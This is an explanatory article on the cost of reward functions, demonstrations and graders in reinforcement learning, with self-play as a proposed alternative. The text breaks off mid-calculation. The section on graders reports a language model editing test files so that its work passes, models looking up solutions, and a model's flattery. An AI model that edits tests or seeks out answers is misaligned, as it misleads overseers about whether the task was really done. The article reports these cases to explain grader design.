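# The cost of reward functions and demonstrations in reinforcement learning, and self-play between agents as a way to reduce it

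## Rewards, demonstrations and the 2019 argument against relying on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards behavior that scores higher. Someone has to decide what earns a high score, usually by writing a scoring rule, called the reward function, or by recording people doing the task so that the agent can copy them. Both take work, much of which has to be repeated for each new task. Self-play is one proposal for reducing this work. Agents train against or alongside copies of themselves, and when one improves, the other faces a harder problem. Researchers have used self-play in board games since at least the 1990s, later in simulated robotics, and more recently with language models.

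### A robot arm and two bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on another, a task that illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The simulation advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. At each step the agent receives the state, which consists of the angles and speeds of six arm joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from the fingertips to each brick. An agent that sees only part of its situation, such as a robot in a maze, has to act on a partial observation instead. The agent responds to the state with an action, a set of nine numbers that set the speeds of the joints. A neural network serves as the policy, the rule that turns states into actions. Each attempt, called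 an episode, stops after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and a new one begins from a different random position.

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. In the simplest version of the stacking task it is 1 when the first brick sits on the second and 0 at all other times. Training aims at the sum of these numbers over the episode, the return, and most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

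G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, and a single reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, so the arm would gain nothing by reaching for a brick that it could stack two seconds later. The designer chooses both γ and the reward function. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random starting positions and anything else random in the task.

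The search in the Lego experiment uses two networks, a policy that chooses the arm's actions and a critic that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The arm follows the policy with some random noise added, and the system stores what happened. The critic learns from this stored experience, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimated returns. If no episode ever earns a reward, the stored experience contains no evidence that one action is better than another, so the policy cannot improve.

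### Writing a reward, or showing the task

When Popov and colleagues gave the arm only the 0-or-1 reward, it did not learn the full task, because random motion almost never grasps a brick, lifts it and sets it down squarely on another. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it depends only on the outcome. A dense reward also gives credit at many steps along the way, and adding extra rewards as hints towards the goal is called reward shaping. Popov and colleagues designed the following set of extra rewards by hand.

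| What the arm is doing | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving its fingertips towards the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Holding its fingertips within a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Holding the first brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Moving the held brick towards the stacking position | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Completing the stack | 1 |

The researchers then tried subsets of the rewards, with both bricks starting on the table. When they added a reward for grasping to the one for stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but learning still stalled once the arm could grasp. The arm learned to stack only with the full set of rewards. This took under 10 million steps of experience, which the researchers equate to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. In one of the failures along the way, the arm held on to its brick and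 never stacked it, because the rewards for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began.

The alternative is to show the agent what to do. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem, in which a simulated arm must stack up to six blocks. A person steered the arm through a virtual reality interface while the system recorded each state and action. The researchers limited themselves to 100 demonstrations. They rejected more than half of their stacking recordings because the demonstrator had knocked the tower over when letting go of a block.

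The simplest use of such recordings is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action. If aᵢ is what the person did in state sᵢ, and π(sᵢ) is what the policy would do there, training minimizes the sum of the squared differences ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² over the recordings, without using a reward. The cloned policy succeeded 65% of the time at stacking two blocks, but only 1% of the time at stacking three. Reinforcement learning from a sparse reward, without demonstrations, scored 0% on both tasks. Nair and colleagues reached 99% on both by keeping the sparse reward and adding the cloning term only in states where the critic rated the person's action above the policy's own. The method that worked best therefore needed both the recordings and a reward function, although the reward function was a short one that checked whether every block lay within 5 cm of its target.

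The 0% result comes from one algorithm and does not show that demonstrations are necessary. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) cites two earlier systems that stacked two blocks from a sparse reward with no demonstrations. One chose its own practice tasks from a small collection, favoring those on which its rate of progress was changing most. The other gathered experience from several policies that pursued auxiliary objectives. In both cases, people seem to have avoided recording demonstrations by specifying the collection of tasks or the auxiliary objectives instead.

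Demonstrations can also replace reward shaping. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) had a person physically guide a robot through the motion. On four simulated insertion tasks, an agent trained with demonstrations did better than the same algorithm without them, and it needed no engineered reward.

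Language models also learn from demonstrations and rewards. Murphy describes their initial training on web text as behavior cloning, and the next stage often adds example responses that people wrote. Reinforcement learning can follow, with rewards based on checking a mathematical answer against the correct one or running tests on code.

### The argument in the 2019 paper

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. In the introduction, they explain why they thought this was a better way to develop capable agents than specifying tasks one at a time. Their explanation contains four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

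One claim is that writing reward functions and collecting demonstrations takes time and money. The table of payments and the rejected recordings of falling towers are examples of this work, and each effort produced a single skill.

Another objection is that an agent training alone on a fixed task can become only as skilled as the task requires. Once the arm stacks the bricks every time, as fast as its joints allow, its return is at the maximum and further training cannot raise it. This would be a problem even if reward functions took no effort to write. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had made a similar point a few months earlier in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, using a solitaire version of Go as an example. They added that if the environment limits the agent, researchers who want more capable agents must keep building new environments, which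 they compare to designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

Baker and colleagues forecast that direct supervision, in which people specify each task, very likely will not scale to behavior of unlimited complexity. This claim goes further than the one about cost, because a laboratory might afford a hundred hand-written tasks and still have no way to produce an endless series of them, each harder than the last.

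One response to that forecast is to do without tasks altogether and reward an agent for novelty or surprise, an approach called intrinsic motivation. An OpenAI post about the hide-and-seek work mentions two ways to measure this: the error of a predictive model, and a count of the states the agent has visited, with a larger reward for rarer ones. Nobody has to define a stack of bricks, but an arm trained this way gets as much reward for sweeping the bricks onto the floor as for stacking them, if it has not done so before. A person also has to choose which features of the world go into the count. Baker and colleagues treat intrinsic motivation as the main rival to their own approach, and object that undirected exploration works poorly as environments become more complex.

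Their own method depends on the claim that competing agents can supply new tasks for each other. The model is biological evolution, in which one organism's successful strategy gives its neighbors a new problem, and their solutions create problems in turn. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They wrote that training an agent to do something complex normally takes a complex environment, and that such environments are difficult to create. In a contest, the opponent provides much of the complexity, so simple rules can lead to elaborate behavior. Difficulty also adjusts by itself, since an opponent of about the same skill is neither impossible nor trivial to beat.

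A reader can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. A roboticist could agree that shaping rewards takes a lot of work but doubt that the ceiling on improvement matters, since a factory arm that stacks reliably doesn't need to improve indefinitely. Someone else could accept the whole argument about supervision but doubt that competition will produce the particular skills people want.

### Self-play, autocurricula and what "self-supervised" means

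Self-play means training an agent against or alongside current or past copies of itself, or with a partner that learns at the same time. Leibo and colleagues explain that past copies are appealing because they give the agent an opponent that is neither too strong nor too weak, and because an agent that learns to exploit its own errors is then under pressure to correct them. The term "autocurriculum" comes from the same paper. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning, for example by putting easy ones first. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises because several learners are adapting to one another.

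Researchers were using competition between agents before the current terms for it existed. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures by having them compete for possession of a cube. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon largely by playing against itself and was, according to Leibo and colleagues, the first program to play the game competitively with human experts. AlphaGo later used a refined version of this approach to play Go. Board games suit self-play because their rules determine who wins, so nobody has to design a reward. Bansal and colleagues applied self-play to simulated physical contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, where the outcome depends on balance and dexterity and the researchers had to write the scoring themselves.

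In their 2019 paper, Baker and colleagues describe what happened in hide-and-seek as a "self-supervised autocurriculum". "Self-supervised" here means that the agents create challenges for each other. When the hiders learned to build shelters out of movable boxes, the seekers had a new problem to solve, and no researcher had specified that problem or decided when it should appear. The term usually describes training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text.

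In hide-and-seek, the hiders receive +1 at each step if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives −10. During an opening phase, when the seekers cannot move, every agent's reward is zero. The researchers also built the world, with its physics, walls, boxes and ramps, and gave the agents the ability to grab objects and lock them in place. OpenAI's post calls the hide-and-seek objective the only supervision and points out that nothing in it rewards an agent for touching an object. The objective is shorter to specify than the stacking rewards, which separately reward reaching, grasping and carrying, and it leaves open how to win. It is still a handwritten reward function in an environment that people designed. The post adds that building environments is not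 easy, and that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in ways the builders did not intend.

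## Why a reward function is hard to write

A sparse reward is usually easy to write, but an agent may almost never earn it by chance, as happened with the stacking arm. The odds worsen quickly as tasks get longer. If success takes 20 correct moves in a row and an agent picks each one at random from four options, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. An agent rewarded for each correct move needs only a few tries per move. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that sparse rewards are less common in practice for this reason, although they are simpler to understand.

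A dense reward has a different weakness because it rewards the agent for following the designer's guesses about how to do the task, as well as for achieving the goal. If the reward for following one of those guesses is too large, the policy that maximizes the total reward may not be the one the designer wanted.

### A hint that pays better than the goal

Suppose an agent in a corridor starts five steps from a goal. Arriving earns 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 for every step toward the goal and takes nothing away for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal gives a return of

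1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

The agent could also step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. It then earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Pacing back and forth is worth more than three times as much as arriving at the goal. Even when the agent is one step away, arriving earns 11, while turning back to pace earns about 49.7. The designer could raise the reward for arriving to 100, which would solve the problem at this discount factor. But at a discount factor of 0.999, pacing is worth about 500, and the designer would have to raise the reward again.

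Real agents have behaved this way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. The arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it also earned reward without completing its task.

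Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. Language models have done this with the programs that grade their answers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the term unfairly blames the agent for correctly maximizing a flawed function. They compare the behavior to using a legal loophole.

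### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

One remedy is to charge the agent for going back roughly what it earned for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form that such a charge must take. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

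F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps left. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−5) − (−4) = −0.95.

To see what this does to a whole episode, add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, all that remains is

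γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

When the agent reaches the goal, no steps are left, so Φ(end) is 0 and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start), which is 5. If the agent paces forever instead, γᴺ shrinks toward zero, so the shaping gives it the same total bonus of 5.

| Reward | Return for walking to the goal | Return for pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for arriving | 9.6 | 0 |
| 10 for arriving, plus 1 for each step forward | 14.5 | 50.3 |
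| 10 for arriving, plus potential-based shaping | 14.6 | 5 |

The gap between the two behaviors is 9.6 in both the first row and the last. In general, no action can change where the agent started, so the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from that state, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward other than this kind of shaping can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless.

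This result can fail when episodes end in states with different potentials. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) considers an agent choosing between two final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first earns γ × 1,000 and entering the second earns 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the first, which is the wrong choice, whenever γ is above about 0.1. This happens because the term γᴺΦ(end) depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops restores the guarantee. This includes episodes that stop because time has run out, as the stacking arm's did after 150 steps. Grześ also reports that in games with several learners, shaping of this form doesn't change the Nash equilibria,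 the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This is useful for self-play, where researchers sometimes add shaping rewards too.

The designer still has to choose the potential. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but anyone who knew that would have largely solved the task already. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated it on a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

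A bad potential can slow learning. Many algorithms keep a table that estimates the return from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to the table's entries before training, so it gives the agent better or worse first guesses. If the guesses are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but an agent may still take far too long to find that policy. The guarantee also assumes that the designer has already written down the true reward, which is the hard part of many tasks.

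### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Driving has no obvious true reward. A good trip makes progress, avoids collisions, obeys the law, uses little fuel and keeps the passengers comfortable, and a designer has to combine all of this into one number. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, adding terms that, for example, rewarded cars for staying near the center of the lane or steering straight, or penalized them for changing lanes. These terms usually encourage reasonable driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes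 a target.

The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to their authors for missing information. Eight of the ten used shaping. None of the eight described which terms were hints and which were the actual objective, or discussed whether the hints might change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues then compared two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to compute both returns, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed scored higher, probably because the rewards for progress in the first half of the trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

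The two reward functions that passed had a less visible problem. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. These scores rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still does better than a parked one, averaging 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Parking scores better only if more than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine reward functions and converted it to kilometers per collision. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score better than a parked one. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 is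 large enough to allow for considerable error.

One argument for a small crash penalty is that an agent that cannot drive yet will crash often, and a large penalty may teach it that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that a designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward function would describe what people want from the car, unlike the published ones.

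The trained cars may not have driven as badly as their reward functions allowed. The review found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, which it attributes to designers having already caught them by trial and error. Designers from eight papers described how they had arrived at their reward functions. All of them had started with a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the sum until they were satisfied. This catches failures that show up in testing, but it also ties the reward function to the algorithm and the length of training that the designer happened to use.

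### Thirty practitioners and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how strong that link is in a small simulated world, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this world has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

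The researchers trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. How well a reward function worked depended heavily on the setting. The correlations between rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents trained on it averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, they averaged about 5,000 to 20,000. Comparing different algorithms on a smaller set of 107 reward functions gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

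Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students but including seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those who produced the ten best agents received a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers reduced it to 4-by-4 for the rest.

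Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, meaning that a perfect learner would not have maximized the true score. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighboring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, −1 to being both, which they considered the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this function is to stay at the water and drink forever. As in the corridor, a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely beats a larger one that requires a trip. 83% of the participants ranked the states by how good they seemed, while only 30% remarked on how rewards would add up over time.

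Of them, 97% also added hints, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward. This suggests that some reward shaping comes from habit rather than need, at least on a task this small.

Booth and colleagues count a reward function as overfit if the participant had earlier tried another one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants to whom it applied (68%) had overfit. But participants were asked to produce the best agent with an algorithm of their choice, so fitting the reward function to that algorithm was sensible. Overfitting becomes a problem if someone later reuses the reward function with a different algorithm or uses it to compare two algorithms. The study also covered only one toy world.

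Even setting the weights in a reward function can take many attempts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with advanced degrees weighted eight reward terms that someone else had written for a simulated lunar lander. Those who worked with ordinary feedback changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final versions touched down on the landing pad 20% of the time. A second group also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The groups had only five and six people, so the success rates are very uncertain.

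### Language models that write the reward

Much of this work consists of writing short programs, training agents and revising the programs, so researchers have used language models to do it. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes how Eureka works. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of candidate reward functions. The system trains a separate policy on each one and measures how well each policy does the task. It keeps the reward function that produced the best policy and sends the language model a summary of how the value of each term in that function changed during training. The language model then writes a new batch, and the cycle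 repeats.

In one run of Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but after a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best function, which combined terms for reaching, pressing and centering, and the language model revised it.

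An automated search replaces a person's trial and error with a computer's. In most of the 2026 paper's searches, finding a single reward function required training 40 policies, usually for a million steps each. The experiments took about 1,500 searches and 200,000 calls to language models in total. One method, CARD, trained only four policies per search. It did worse than the others, but by less than the tenfold difference in training would suggest.

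The paper's main contribution is a benchmark called BIRD, which runs different systems of this kind under the same conditions. Its authors compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions and recombines them, came out ahead on three of the four groups of tasks. The others were hard to tell apart. The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks, some from earlier papers and some of their own invention. Only four clearly helped:

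- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the model see its last four turns

Adding tips on reward engineering to the prompt was one of the 26 changes that did not clearly help. Intuitions about how to automate reward design seem to transfer between tasks about as poorly as the reward functions in Booth's grid transferred between algorithms.

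Automated methods also need someone to define what counts as a good policy. Eureka selects the best candidates by a task score. For the button task, that score can simply check whether the arm pressed the button. On three of BIRD's four groups of tasks, however, Eureka and most of the other methods ranked candidates by the environment's own reward function, which people had written by hand. The language model never saw that function's code, but the search still favored candidates that scored well on it.

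Because of flaws in those handwritten functions, policies could score well while behaving badly. In HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of the 67 learned policies examined reached at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling. The robots flailed, and human raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check that training wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two simple movement programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backward, the other made it rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In another task, in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

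The ratings came from a small study in which two people, both of whom helped write the paper, scored 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task and less well on whether it had moved naturally. The ratings alone would not support a precise estimate of how often high scores go with unwanted behavior. But the force on the patient's arm and the backward hopping do not depend on the ratings, and either one shows that this can happen.

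Some systems avoid the handwritten score. RDA, one of the six methods, uses a model that can interpret images to judge, from frames of each policy's attempts, whether the robot has done the task. The model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On the best ones its error was almost twice as large, so it was least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, where the search most depended on it.

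*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for styles of movement that are hard to put into code. A robot dog told to trot can earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. ROOT has a model watch videos of each trained policy and describe what is wrong, and it keeps a record of which changes to the reward function led to which behavior. A video model also scored how well the policies matched the request, and across seven tasks ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, while the best earlier method averaged 3.56. Human evaluators preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of direct comparisons, a much smaller advantage. When a four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, an older method, Text2Reward, did much better than ROOT on a measure based on which feet touched the ground, even though the video model rated Text2Reward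 far lower.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can often recognize a good trot or a smooth landing without being able to write a formula for it. Another way to replace handwritten rewards makes use of this. A person watches two clips of an agent and picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward function that fits many such choices. The standard version, which Muslimani and colleagues trace to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, adds up the network's predicted rewards over each clip and turns the totals R(A) and R(B) into a probability:

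P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If clip A's total is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers it. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then learns from the network's rewards. Muslimani and colleagues used a variant of this method to produce cars with distinct driving styles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7.

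Comparing video clips removes the need to choose weights or hints, but a person has to watch the clips. In the lunar lander study, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos for a task with eight known reward terms. The researchers also had to make sure that the clips showed varied behavior, so they recorded agents trained on different reward functions. A new preference, such as a different driving style, requires new comparisons.

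The method also depends on what a viewer can see. In the BIRD study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. Someone watching a video can see the arm reach the patient but can't see how hard it is pressing.

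## What tasks and graders cost for language models

A computer can often check the text and code that language models produce more easily than it can judge how a robot moves. Companies that train these models score each attempt at a task with a grader, which is either a program or a second model. They need thousands of tasks, each with its own way of checking the result, and dozens of startups now build and sell them. The startups' prices roughly indicate how much it costs to specify tasks by hand.

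### A bug, a set of tests and a score

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong date for events on February 29. To turn this bug into a training task, someone has to supply a prompt, an environment and a grader. The prompt is a description of the problem and an instruction to fix it. The environment is a copy of the program's code from before the fix, on an isolated virtual computer, with tools for reading, editing and running the code. The grader runs a set of tests. One test checks February 29 and fails until the bug is gone, while the others check that the model hasn't broken features that already worked. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so the reward is sparse.

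*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project builds such tasks automatically. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It keeps those that developers accepted and that came with a clear description and new or modified tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the system runs the tests with and without the developer's fix. At least one test must fail without the fix, all the failing tests must pass with it, and the fix must not make any other test fail. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, has a language model plant new bugs in working code and keeps those that break at least one test.

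These methods are cheap partly because software developers had already found the bugs, fixed them and written the tests for their own purposes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Private code is harder to get, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their code into tasks.

Developers have to build most other tasks from scratch. To train a model to use websites, a company might build a working copy of a rental site and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom apartment in a city on certain dates. A grader then checks the answer. One copy of the site can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one.

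For some work, such as giving medical advice, no simple program can check the answer. Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and a second language model then scores each attempt against it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for a test of health advice.

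### What buyers pay

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for an article that Epoch AI, a research organization, published in early 2026. Several of them put the usual price of a task between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software task can cost $20,000. Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter.

Environments for using websites and office software cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Cheap copies may be poor value, since one lab researcher complained that many are too buggy to be useful.

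A lab pays more if it wants to be the only customer. Two founders of environment companies separately estimated that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The higher price compensates the seller for giving up other customers, so an exclusive task doesn't necessarily take more work to build.

All these prices are informal estimates. Nine of the 18 people gave interviews and nine sent written comments, and some of them sell environments. Barber and Denain also expected the market to look quite different within a year. Investors were still putting money into it that summer. In July, Dina (2026) reported on one such company's funding in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

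*The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives more recent figures for the pay of the people who do the work. In the four weeks to December 4, 2026, advertised pay for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying, for jobs open to US residents. At $300 an hour, $2,000 pays for less than seven hours of an expert's time and a $200 task pays for 40 minutes, before the seller has covered any other costs.

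### Graders that models can fool

A model that passes the tests without fixing the bug gets the same score as one that fixes it. Patel and Kourabi describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the test file so that all the tests would pass. A model may also find the solution online, or search the project's saved history for the version in which a developer fixed the bug.

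Each of these loopholes needs a different repair. The builder can restore the original tests before grading, block internet access, and delete the later versions of the code. But the builder first has to find the loophole, either by thinking of it or by running a model on the task and noticing that some of its high scores are undeserved. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Interviewees consistently described resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Patel and Kourabi argue that reward hacking is much harder to prevent in language models than in robots, because language models have many more possible actions.

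Closing every loophole doesn't guarantee good work. A researcher at a newer AI company pointed out that many solutions can pass the same tests, although some are better designed than others. Graders based on human opinion have other weaknesses. Patel and Kourabi attribute the flattering behavior of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on users' preferences.

### Experts and difficulty

Someone also has to supervise the people who write the tasks. Domain experts design problems, write model solutions and decide how to score them, usually on contracts of at least three months. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated, check that they have verified their answers, and make sure they are not having a language model do the job.

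A task also has to suit the model that will train on it. Training of this kind compares a model's attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

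At a pass rate of 0.2%, the chance falls to 12%, and most batches of 64 attempts would teach the model nothing.

When a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be too hard for now or impossible because of a mistake in the prompt or the grader. One way to find out is to pay another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Some buyers might still include a few tasks with a 0% pass rate, because the model may learn to solve them later in training. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and said a lab might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

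As models improve, labs have to replace tasks that have become too easy, but they can reuse a copy of a website for later models by writing harder tasks for it.

Even a small set of problems can take a lot of work to select. According to Patel and Kourabi, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers in one stage of training its Qwen model. The questions had to be new to the model, cover many subjects, and be as hard as possible but still within its abilities. Finding such questions takes extensive filtering and repeated trials with the model. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and, Patel and Kourabi say, used far more examples.

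### A budget for 10,000 tasks

At the prices in the interviews, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. The lab also pays for the computing power to train on them, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated at about $2,400 per task. They wrote the article for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, and used the estimate to argue that labs should spend more on each task.

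Their calculation begins with the length of an attempt, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts at each task, and five training runs that use the task:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50 per attempt

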